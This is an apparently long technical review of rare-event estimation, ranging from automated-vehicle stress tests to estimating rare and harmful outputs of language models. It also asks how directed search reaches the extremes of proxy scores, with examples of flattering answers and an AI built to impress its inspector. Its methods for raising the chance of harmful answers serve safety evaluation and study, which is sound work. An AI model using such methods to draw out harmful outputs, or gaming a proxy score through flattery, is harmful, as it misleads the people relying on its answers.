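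Their conclusion that lengthwise errors matter more than sideways ones is doubtful. They base it on lengthwise errors varying more among the collisions, but an error necessary for every collision would hardly vary. The leftward shift may be such an error. A better test would be to remove one kind of error at a time and rerun the simulations.

For each of the nine diffusion collisions, Warner and colleagues also computed how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid the car. In four, the required deceleration exceeded 7 meters per second squared, the most the truck's brakes can deliver, so they classed those collisions as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

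Waiting too long to brake can make a collision unavoidable. A truck closing at 10 meters per second on a car 20 meters ahead needs to decelerate at only 2.5 meters per second squared to avoid hitting it. If the truck does nothing for 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks to 5 meters and the required deceleration rises to 10 meters per second squared. In the truck study, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, while the required deceleration exceeded the braking limit only 0.23 seconds before. An earlier response might have prevented some of the four "unavoidable" collisions.

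Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly and to return unavoidable ones, which is a common complaint about the method. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

### The missing failure rate

By the 3/N rule, 2,000 plain runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 0.15% for this scenario and noise model. The study therefore cannot show that either search reaches one-in-a-billion failures.

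The difference in the number of simulations is also smaller than it appears in the table. Choosing the settings for stress testing took 15 trials of 300 runs each, so with the 1,000 training runs, the search used 5,500 simulations before its evaluation began. The same number of plain runs would either have found a collision or lowered the bound to about 0.055%.

Neither search estimated the truck's probability of failure. Despite the title of their article, Warner and colleagues computed no importance weights, so the collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% measure only how often the searches found collisions.

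Norden and colleagues estimated a failure rate for OpenPilot. They first found failures by multilevel splitting, then trained a generative model on them. They could compute the model's density exactly, which allowed them to weight its samples. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. This happened in about one in 10,000 ten-second simulations, or once every 1,250 miles. For events this rare, the weighted estimate had about a hundredth of the variance of a plain Monte Carlo estimate that used as many runs as the whole search.

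They also fed OpenPilot rendered camera images, so the perception errors came from its own vision software. In one crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The software's uncertainty about the car ahead was correctly high, but its average estimate of the car's position had shifted forward. The planner relied on that average and accelerated into the car. Independent position errors, like those in the truck study, would seldom reproduce a mistake that lasts as long as the glare.

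## Rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The base distribution is the model's distribution over texts. Researchers can calculate the exact probability of any given text under this distribution, whereas in the driving studies they had to fit the base distribution to recorded traffic or take it from a specification.

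Rare outputs are hard to find because a language model can produce so many different texts. GPT-2 Small is an early model with about 120 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so it can produce about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens.

### An importance weight for each token

If the proposal q is a second model that writes in the same way as the original model p, the importance weight of a text is a product with one factor per token:

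w = p(token 1)/q(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1)/q(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(last token | all before it)/q(last token | all before it)

Small mismatches compound over a long sequence. A bigger problem is that early tokens affect how likely later ones are. In a made-up two-word story, the first word is "dragon" with probability 10⁻⁴. The second word is a particular rare word with probability 10⁻⁵ after "dragon", but only 10⁻¹⁰ after any other word. The rare word then appears with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, and ten times out of eleven it follows "dragon".

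A proposal could raise the rare word's probability to one half after every first word and change nothing else. Half of its stories would then contain the rare word, but 95% of batches of 1,000 stories would include none in which it follows "dragon". Those batches would give an estimate of about 10⁻¹⁰, an eleventh of the true value. A good proposal would also begin about ten stories in eleven with "dragon". It has to adjust the probability of each early token according to how likely the rare word is to follow, after every possible beginning.

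### Random prompts

An output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because the model seldom samples it from a given prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first kind. They drew prompts at random and always took the model's highest-scoring token, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. The rare event was that this token matched a chosen target.

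The experiments used small models with one, two or four layers, and eight distributions of prompts, such as random hexadecimal digits or English words, in which every token was independent of the others. The reference probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model roughly 65,000 times. The reference probabilities are rough for the rarest targets, because a target with probability 10⁻⁹ is the model's top-ranked output for only about four of the 4.3 billion prompts.

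Wu and Hilton compared four methods:

- Independent-token importance sampling makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise the target's score there. It treats the positions separately.
- Markov chain importance sampling draws whole prompts with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the target's score and T sets how strongly the score counts. It can exploit tokens that matter only in combination.
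- Recombination uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. It splits the activations from each ordinary prompt into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every part of one kind with every part of the other, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.
- The normal-curve method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the probability that the gap closes.

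The table converts their average squared errors in log probability into a typical error factor. The top row uses the best single guess for all targets, and plain Monte Carlo could do no better with so few runs.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombination | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 4 | 6 | 7 |
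| Markov chain importance sampling | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling performed best, and its Markov chain version did better in the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. These figures make every method look more accurate than it is. Wu and Hilton first adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers, partly because many estimates were zero, and that adjustment is impossible for an event whose probability is unknown.

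Recombination and the normal curve did worse than importance sampling, but they don't require finding a prompt that triggers the target. Estimating a probability can be much easier than finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function for which nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given output. Importance sampling would fail on it, but anyone can estimate the probability of a given output by treating the function as random. Similarly, the chance that a random guess opens the combination lock follows directly from the number of digits.

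The recombination method assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, but they are only uncorrelated. More samples cannot correct the resulting error. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved and then leveled off, still worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this assumption with a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the activations from ordinary prompts. They then run adaptive multilevel splitting on the activations, using the target's lead over the alternatives as the score. Under a loss that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, recombination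 could do better because it tends to overestimate.

If the fitted distribution is wrong, more samples cannot correct it, as with the traffic model for automated cars. The search may also reach activations that no actual prompt produces.

### A proposal made from the model itself

Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the model's sampling. For their proposal distribution, they add a small set of parameters to the same model and train only those. This changes the token probabilities after every possible beginning of a text at once, and a computer can still calculate the exact probability of any text under the modified model.

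In most of their tests, the event is that a target token v appears anywhere in the text. Counting appearances would give no guidance until the first one. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a graded score that changes smoothly with the parameters, so that a computer can work out which small change raises it fastest. For a text of L tokens the surrogate is

S = (1/L) × sum over steps of ln q(v | text so far)

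It registers an increase in the target's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ even if the token has never appeared. A penalty R measures how far the proposal has drifted from the original model. At every step it takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token:

R = sum over steps of D(q(· | text so far), p(· | text so far))

Training maximizes the average of S − λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One run of the method, which they call Iterative Unalignment, works as follows:

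1. Generate 128 texts from the current proposal, which at the start is the original model.
2. Compute S and R along each text.
3. Change the added parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average of S − λR.
4. Adjust λ, and return to step 1 until 300 rounds are complete.
5. Freeze the proposal, draw fresh texts from it, and compute the importance-sampling estimate with exact weights.

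The surrogate guides only the training. In step 5, a plain check of whether the event occurred decides which texts count.

We can calculate the best trade-off by hand for a ten-token text in which a particular token has probability 10⁻¹⁰ at every step. Even with the stronger penalty, λ = 10, the objective is highest when the token's probability is about 0.06% per step, so that it appears in about 0.6% of texts, millions of times more often than it originally did. With λ = 1, the best probability is about 0.6% per step, and the token appears in about 5% of texts.

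The penalty puts the altered model first in the divergence, whereas the cross-entropy method puts the perfect proposal first. The penalty therefore depends mainly on texts that the altered model often generates. Yang and colleagues chose this order because a batch of 128 texts is enough to estimate the penalty reliably. The chi-square divergence from the variance formula depends mostly on texts that most batches miss. With a chi-square penalty instead, the weights of the event texts spread over many more orders of magnitude.

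The dragon story illustrates a weakness in the training formula. Each update takes the sampled texts as given and raises the target's probability after the words already there. The formula does not directly favor an early word such as "dragon" for making the target more likely later. The model can learn to do this only indirectly, through the parameters that all steps share. This may explain some of the remaining error.

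### Adjusting the penalty

A penalty that is too strong leaves many batches without an event, while one that is too weak lets the proposal collapse. For instance, a collapsed proposal might give the target token from the earlier example a probability of 0.9 at every step. Every text then contains the token, usually about nine times. But under the original model, a text that contains the token almost always contains it just once, and the proposal has only a 9 × 10⁻⁹ chance of writing such a text. The texts it writes have weights of practically zero, so the estimate is far too low even though the event occurs in every sample. Yang and colleagues observed severe underestimates of this kind when they held the penalty at a low fixed value.

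Their remedy is to adjust λ after every batch according to how unequal the importance weights are. They measure this with the effective sample size ratio:

ratio = (sum of w)² / (B × sum of w²)

where B is the number of texts. The ratio is 1 when all the weights are equal, and 1/B when a single text carries all the weight. The update is

new λ = λ × exp(0.01 × (target ratio − observed ratio))

with a lower limit of 0.1. The penalty grows when the weights are more unequal than the target allows and shrinks when they are less so. Until a tenth of the batch contains the event, the rule uses all 128 texts and a target of 0.005. After that it uses only the texts that contain the event, with a target of 0.1. Since the ratio for 128 texts cannot fall below 1/128, or about 0.008, the rule can only relax the penalty during the early stage. It begins to respond to bad weights once the event is common.

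The ratio also depends only on the weights in the batch, so Yang and colleagues treat it as rough feedback for setting λ and not as proof that the proposal covers the event.

### What a surrogate can afford to miss

A surrogate that covers too much mostly just wastes samples. Suppose the event requires two tokens, X and Y, and the surrogate rewards only X. If Y appears in one in ten of the texts that contain X, nine tenths of those texts fail the final check, and the estimate needs roughly ten times as many samples. The user can see why, because the failed texts count as zeros.

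A surrogate that misses part of the event does more harm. Suppose the event is X or Y, and the surrogate again rewards only X. Texts with Y alone stay about as rare as before, or become rarer as probability moves to X. Like failure B in the two-failure system, they almost never appear in a batch. If Y accounts for 99% of the event's probability, the typical estimate is a hundred times too low. The penalty does not help, because it only limits how strongly the proposal concentrates on texts the surrogate rewards. It cannot bring in texts the surrogate does not reward.

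Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch in a small experiment. They trained one proposal to produce the token "connect", then used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. One was the appearance of "connect", and the others either accepted alternative tokens or required additional ones. The error was smallest for "connect" alone and grew as the event became broader or narrower. The researchers call the results preliminary.

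### Tests against known probabilities

The full evaluation covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For 246 events, the output had to contain a single specified token; for ten, it had to contain three specified tokens, in either a fixed order or any order; and for 63, a simple word-counting classifier had to rate it as profane. GPT-2 generated 10, 30 or 50 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time", and Gemma-2 generated 10.

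Plain Monte Carlo could not have supplied the correct answers for the rarest events, but there is a shortcut when the event is the appearance of a single token v. At every step of an ordinary text, the model computes the probability that v comes next, whether or not v is drawn. The sum of these probabilities until v first appears or the text ends has an expected value exactly equal to the probability of the event. Every text contributes to the estimate, and the same texts can be used for every token in the vocabulary. With about a million texts per setting, the reference for a GPT-2 event of probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ had a relative error of 0.74%. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 4.6 trillion texts to match that error.

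The shortcut is therefore a far better estimator for these events than the method under test. Yang and colleagues left it out of all the methods they compared because most real failures have no such structure. The reference values for the other events are less precise, with relative errors of 7% and 9% for the rarest three-token events and 15% to 18% for the rarest ten-token profanity events.

The main comparison asked how much computing each approach needed for 95% of repeated estimates to come within a factor of ten of the truth. For GPT-2 and single-token events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the averages over ten events were:

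| Length of text | Texts drawn after training | Texts for plain Monte Carlo | Time, training included | Time for plain Monte Carlo | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 8.7 × 10⁷ | 4 minutes | 4.7 days | 1,750-fold |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 7.7 × 10⁷ | 11 minutes | 12 days | 1,660-fold |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 9.2 × 10⁷ | 37 minutes | 25 days | 949-fold |

The average saving stayed above 800-fold at every stricter accuracy requirement tested. The median saving was 5,670-fold over all 80 single-token cases with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, including those on Gemma-2.

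These are geometric means, which reduce the effect of occasional failures. At 50 tokens, training plus 1,103 texts should take about 18 minutes, half the average in the table. If one event in ten needed nearly as many texts as plain Monte Carlo, that would explain the difference. When the proposal could not reach the required accuracy, Yang and colleagues added plain samples to make up the shortfall. The trained proposal needed fewer texts than plain Monte Carlo in 230 of 235 single-token cases.

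They also tried a small fixed budget of 128 texts after training, in addition to the 38,400 used in training. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude across the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For an estimate of 10⁻⁹, the true probability would then typically lie between about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is enough to tell a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event, but not from a one-in-a-hundred-million event.

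Training makes the method a poor choice for more common events. At ten tokens, training on GPT-2 takes as long as drawing about 46,000 plain texts. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 3/p texts to estimate a probability p within a factor of ten 95% of the time, so it is faster when p is above roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵. In measurements with three tokens in a fixed order, the method took longer than plain sampling at a probability of 10⁻⁴ but was 35 times faster at 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. For three tokens in any order, it was at most 11 times faster, because the proposal has to cover every order.

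Of the events in the evaluation, the profanity events look most like a real concern about a model's behavior, but they were never rare enough for the method to reduce total computation at this accuracy. The rarest ones at ten tokens had probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. For these, the proposals needed only 64 texts on GPT-2 and 384 on Gemma-2, compared with about 35,000 and 47,000 for plain sampling, but training the proposals took more computation than the smaller samples saved.

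Texts from the proposals can also show how an event happens. For the event that "the", "was" and "village" all appear, one heavily weighted text was "Once upon a time, the village was fooling itself." It reads like something the original model might write, unlike the repetitive texts of a collapsed proposal.

### Methods that failed on the same events

Yang and colleagues gave several older methods the same surrogate as a score. The table shows five single-token events on GPT-2 at ten tokens. The cross-entropy column gives how many times each event occurred in 64,000 fresh texts from the final proposal, and dashes mark events with no reported run.

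| True probability | Altered model: texts with the event | Altered model: estimate | Weighted cross-entropy: occurrences | Markov chains: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | – | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | – | 0 |

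The weighted cross-entropy method barely improved on the original model, which would produce the most common of these events about 39 times in 64,000 texts. In each round, it fitted the proposal to the best 15% of 128 texts, or about 19 texts with unequal weights. The method had already struggled to fit eighty probabilities to a hundred samples, and a language model has far more to fit. Without the weights, the fit concentrated on the few texts used for fitting and severely underestimated the probability. An unweighted search over a much simpler family of alterations gave substantial savings at ten tokens but none at fifty.

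Both approaches used the same score, so the score alone does not explain the difference. The cross-entropy method uses it only to rank finished texts. Iterative Unalignment also uses its slope, which shows how to change each parameter to make the target more likely, even after beginnings where the target did not appear.

The Markov chains start from a text, cut it at a random point, and let the model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject the new version according to its score. They found no events at probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 38% more computing time than the altered model used. This comparison is not fully conclusive, because the chains might have done better with a stronger bias towards high scores. They raised the frequency of the two events they did reach only 1.7-fold and 6-fold, and Yang and colleagues did not tune the strength of the bias for each event. Another method,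 which copies promising partial texts and drops the others, was slightly less efficient than plain Monte Carlo on ten events, because most of the copies came from the same few beginnings.

### Harmful answers and unreadable stories

Other researchers have estimated the probability of events that matter more in practice, but these events are either less rare or the estimates are harder to check. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often safety-trained models give a harmful answer to a fixed request. The study used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and a separate model judged the answers. One model with eight billion parameters answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times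 per request.

The proposal distributions are versions of the model that are more likely to give harmful answers, mixed with the original model to limit the importance weights. The estimates matched those from plain Monte Carlo while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, the comparison with plain Monte Carlo is a weak check, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average.

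The judge's errors also limit the accuracy of the estimate. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues add that building these proposal distributions requires examples of the behavior, which are hard to collect when the behavior is very rare.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a whole deployment. They used extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the average and worst risks on requests they had not tested. Jones and colleagues (2025) had already extrapolated from a small set of prompts to a much larger one on commercial models. This extrapolation does not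 require altering the model, but it starts from estimates for individual prompts and cannot correct errors in them.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, developed the Markov chain method that failed in the comparison above. It requires only the texts a model produces, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model without seeing its parameters. They used it to estimate how often a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula. With the same number of generated tokens, the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. There is no independent check on these estimates. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so they regard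 those as probably right to the order of magnitude.

Many of the least readable stories were nonsense. One included a character called "Trurururu", whose name grew longer until the text consisted of the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The formula counts long words as hard to read, and the model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability once the repetition had started.

### From single tokens to agents

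The evidence for accurate estimates near 10⁻⁹ comes from small models, texts of at most fifty tokens, and events that consist of a single token appearing. Yang and colleagues kept the models small because measuring the spread of the estimates takes a lot of computation. The single-token tests alone took about 25 million passes through a model, each on a batch of 128 texts. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 at the same length and rarity, possibly because its vocabulary is five times larger. Two models are too few to show how the method would behave on a much larger one.

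Length is a further obstacle, because an agent may write thousands of tokens before it does any damage. On GPT-2, training time grew in proportion to the length of the text. At that rate, training one proposal for Gemma-2 would take about three days on a single processor for a 1,000-token text, compared with 45 minutes for ten tokens, and each new prompt or event would need its own proposal. The savings persisted from ten to fifty tokens, but the importance weight of a 1,000-token text has twenty times as many factors as that of the longest text Yang and colleagues tested.

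The surrogates were also known in advance to be informative. When a token defines the event, the token's own probability is an almost ideal score. No comparable formula exists for whether an agent has deleted something important. Yang and colleagues suggest a score for the delete command. This includes more than the failures, so it would be safe if every such failure used that command. But an agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, and the estimate would leave out those failures.

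## How cheaply directed search reaches the extremes of a proxy score

In the cases covered so far, the number of runs needed to reach a rare failure depended more on what guided the search than on how rare the failure was. In the table, a goal of "probability" means the method estimated how often the failure occurs.

| Case | Rarity of the failure | Runs used | What guided the search | Goal met | Check on the result |
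|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-link network, cross-entropy | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105,000 | Length of the shortest route | Probability | Exact integration |
| Normal variable above 6, cross-entropy | 10⁻⁹ | 5,000 | The variable itself | Probability | Exact formula |
| Memory cell, shifted means | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,423 | Pass or fail, and distance from the nominal design | Probability | Plain runs, but only at 10⁻⁴ |
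| Swaying oscillator, subset simulation | 10⁻⁹ | 8,200 | Largest displacement | Probability, to within about 57% | None (a calculation) |
| Breitung's x–y problem, subset simulation | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 4,500 | Safety margin | Some failure, but usually not the likely ones | Exact formula |
| ACAS X, tree search | Unknown | 2,000 to 100,000 per start | Miss distance and log density | Some failure, from 18 of 100 starts | Replay in the simulator |
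| Two-lane highway, trained traffic | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 91,000, plus training | A network trained on dangerous moments | Probability | 234 million plain runs |
| Moon lander, diffusion sampling | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 100,000 | Closeness to failure | Likely failures | Two billion plain runs |
| Commercial truck, stress testing | Unknown, probably below 0.15% | 5,500, before evaluation | Vehicle distance and log density | Some failure | No collision in 2,000 plain runs |
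| Single words from GPT-2, altered model | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 38,700 | The word's own probability and its slope | Probability, to within a factor of ten | Independent reference values |
| Lock that shows only open or shut | 10⁻⁹ | 537 million | Nothing | Some failure | Exact calculation |

For failures with a probability near one in a billion, the number of runs ranges from 2,423 to 537 million. The evidence for the low end is weaker than the table may suggest, because two of the three results with the fewest runs are calculations on very simple systems, and plain simulation could not confirm the third at that rarity. The best-checked result on a realistic system is the highway test, at about one in six million. Nobody measured how rare the ACAS X and truck failures were, so those results show only that directed search found failures where plain sampling found none.

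All of these searches looked for failures, but the methods work on any score. If the score is a proxy, such as a learned model's rating of how helpful an answer is, the same methods will look for the answers with the most extreme ratings.

### The one-in-n objection

Some arguments about badly specified goals depend on such extremes. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, credits the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, with the hypothesis that for most goals people might write down for an advanced AI system, the highest-scoring option would be a strange extreme they didn't intend. If the goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible, the best solution is to make each face as small as possible, producing molecule-sized smileys instead of happy people. Ruling out one strange solution tends to move the maximum to another.

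One objection is that real systems choose the best of some number n of options rather than finding the true maximum. That option is typically about a one-in-n extreme, so if the strange solutions are one in a trillion, a search through a thousand options should almost never find one.

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 essay on the forum LessWrong, warns against searching all possible future worlds for the one a human inspector rates highest. Such a search could find a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering, or a "marketing world", which is optimized entirely to impress the inspector. If we instead take the best of a thousand random worlds, the essay says, "we're very unlikely to encounter a siren or marketing world". It adds that we are also unlikely to find a world of any quality, since that would probably take at least a trillion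 worlds.

Random sampling limits how much selecting by a proxy score can raise the chance of a bad outcome. If a set of bad options has probability b under the base distribution, the chance that n independent draws include any of them is at most n × b. Best-of-n sampling draws n options and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can make a bad outcome at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however badly designed the score is. With a thousand draws, a one-in-a-billion disaster has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being selected.

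The bound applies to n random draws but not to every search that evaluates n options, because a directed search stops drawing from the base distribution after its first batch.

The essay also suggests restricting the options. If 25 yes-or-no decisions determine the future, there are only 2²⁵ possible worlds, or about 33.6 million. This does protect against directed search, because no search can choose an option that isn't there. However, the essay requires that none of the decisions switch on an AI that is itself trying to impress the inspector, because such an AI could search through many more possibilities than the 33.6 million counted.

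### Divergence is not computing cost

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a search's results have moved from the base distribution. Suppose we condition the base distribution on the top fraction q of scores. Every remaining option becomes 1/q times as likely, so

divergence from the base distribution = ln(1/q)

For the top billionth this is ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or about 30 bits.

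Best-of-n has a similar formula. Let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given option. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

divergence of best-of-n = ln n − (n − 1)/n

A divergence of 20 nats therefore takes about a billion draws. Directed search can get there with far fewer evaluations. The last three rows of the next table use the single normal variable from earlier sections:

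| Search | Scores evaluated | How extreme the results are | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 8.2 |
| Best of a billion | 10⁹ | about 1 in a billion | 19.7 |
| Random draws until one is in the top billionth | 10⁹ on average | top billionth | 20.7 |
| Subset simulation | 8,200 | top billionth | about 20.7 |
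| Weighted cross-entropy, four rounds | 4,000 | 56% of samples in the top billionth | 19.0 |
| Unweighted cross-entropy, ten rounds | 10,000 | about 1 in 3 × 10⁶⁸ | 154 |

The unweighted search raises the mean by 1.755 in each round. Shifting a standard normal variable by v gives a divergence of v²/2, so the search's divergence from the base distribution grows with the square of the number of evaluations, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm. After 10,000 evaluations, the divergence is 154 nats for the unweighted search and 8 nats for best-of-n.

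The divergence does set a rough minimum for the number of evaluations. A search guided by T yes-or-no answers can end in at most 2^T different places. If it starts with no information about where a one-in-a-billion target lies, it needs about thirty answers to be sure of reaching it. The 30-digit lock that displays the number of correct digits comes close to this minimum, since it can be opened within 31 tries. Depending on the score, reaching a one-in-a-billion extreme can take from a few dozen evaluations to about a billion.

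The number of evaluations also grows slowly as the target becomes rarer. With 1,000 samples per level, subset simulation needs 16,300 runs to reach a one-in-10¹⁸ event, about twice as many as for a one-in-a-billion event. If the relative error must stay the same, the squared-logarithm law raises that ratio to about four.

### What makes the extremes cheap to reach

Proxies used for optimization are usually graded already. A learned reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer, scores every answer, including mediocre ones. Developers need graded scores because a system learns little from a signal that is zero on almost every attempt. A proxy that is good for training is therefore likely to be good for directed search too.

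Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how much a graded score can help. They worked with diffusion models and wanted the probability that the finished sample is some rare event, such as extreme heat combined with drought. The yes-or-no event has no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth score. At each denoising step, the method does the following:

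1. Move every sample in a population slightly in the direction that raises the score, in addition to the usual denoising.
2. Update each sample's importance weight to correct for that extra push.
3. If the weights have become too unequal, copy the heavily weighted samples and drop the others, then move the copies apart with a Markov chain.

In tests with a climate model on the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain Monte Carlo for events with probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. Subedi and colleagues also proved a bound on the variance for the version without copying. The variance equals that of plain Monte Carlo when there is no steering, and with perfect steering it is close to zero however rare the event is, provided the finished sample is almost independent of the initial noise.

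But perfect steering requires knowing, at every step, the probability that the sample will end in the event. This is the ideal score described earlier, and in practice the method uses an approximation of it. Poor steering leaves the estimate unbiased but can require an impractical number of samples.

A graded score can also lead a search away from the best options. Beam search builds a text step by step and keeps only the W highest-scoring beginnings. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples where it fails unless W grows exponentially with the length of the text.

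A made-up text of sixty yes-or-no choices shows how this can happen. If the first choice is "yes", the text earns a reward of 2⁻²⁹ whatever follows. If it is "no", the text earns a reward of 1 when the last thirty choices are all "no", and 0 otherwise. Suppose the search scores each beginning by its exact expected reward. Through the thirtieth choice, beginnings that start with "yes" score 2⁻²⁹ and those that start with "no" score 2⁻³⁰, so the search keeps the "yes" beginnings. By then there are 537 million of them, and unless the search can hold more than that, it drops every beginning that could have led to the full reward. Random sampling would find the full reward about once in 2.1 billion texts, so the guided search saves little computation.

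The score in this example is a perfectly accurate average, but the best option starts with a beginning that usually leads to worse results. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related family of methods for language models, which keep a population of partial texts and copy the promising ones. It gives simple conditions under which a given number of score evaluations guarantees a certain level of accuracy, and identifies a fundamental limit on all such methods.

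The time and money each evaluation takes also matter. A human judge who needs a minute per option would take about 137 hours to score 8,200 options, while a model that scores a hundred per second would take 82 seconds. At that speed, a thousand machines could score a billion random options in less than three hours, so a fast proxy weakens the one-in-n objection even without directed search. If each evaluation requires building a prototype or running a clinical trial, even a thousand evaluations may be impractical.

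### Extreme scores and bad outcomes

Reaching an extreme score with little compute is not necessarily dangerous, because how strange a one-in-a-billion option looks depends on the base distribution. An image generator that almost always draws realistic faces may still produce a face as its one-in-a-billion image. If the base distribution instead picks the color of every pixel at random, even a one-in-a-billion image is noise, and a recognizable face is far rarer. In the siren-worlds essay, even good worlds may be one in a trillion, or 27.6 nats from the base distribution. A search that never goes that far would avoid siren worlds, but it would not find good worlds either.

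The danger also depends on where the proxy is wrong. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy measures it exactly, except that one output in a million triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score. The faulty outputs are scattered at random, so following the score upwards doesn't lead to them. The highest-scoring of a thousand random outputs has about a 0.1% chance of being faulty, while the highest-scoring of a million has a 63% chance. A directed search that follows the score upwards for 8,200 evaluations can reach outputs whose true quality is one in a billion, with less than a 1% chance of encountering the bug.

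That search misses the extremes of the proxy, whose top billionth starts at about 13.1 and consists almost entirely of faulty outputs. Subset simulation misses the main failure region of Breitung's x–y problem for a similar reason. Missing these regions would mislead an engineer estimating a failure probability, but it helps a designer who wants good outputs. The one-in-n objection is therefore strong against isolated errors, because the chance of finding one depends mainly on how many options the search evaluates.

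It is much weaker if the error rises gradually. Suppose the proxy is the sum of quality and flattery, which are independent standard normal variables, and an answer becomes harmful when flattery exceeds 4. About one ordinary answer in 32,000 is harmful. The best of 10,000 random answers is harmful about 4% of the time. Among answers in the top billionth of the proxy, 69% are harmful. A cross-entropy search can reach those answers in a few thousand runs, because each small increase in flattery raises the score slightly.

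Quality rises too. In the top billionth, average quality is about 4.4 standard deviations above normal, the same as average flattery. These answers would be excellent if flattery did no harm. The proxy's extremes are bad here because we assume that flattery does harm, which the score doesn't account for.

The smiley example resembles the flattery case, because shrinking each face a little makes room for a few more. Yudkowsky's hypothesis requires that the strange solutions score highest and that the search can reach them, for example by following a steadily rising score. It doesn't depend on how many random options a system examines.

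### Searching without a likelihood term

A directed search can also find less typical options than conditioning would. Conditioning on the top billionth keeps the remaining options in their original proportions, so most of them score just above the threshold and are ordinary in every feature that barely affects the score. A search that only maximizes the score does nothing to preserve those ordinary features.

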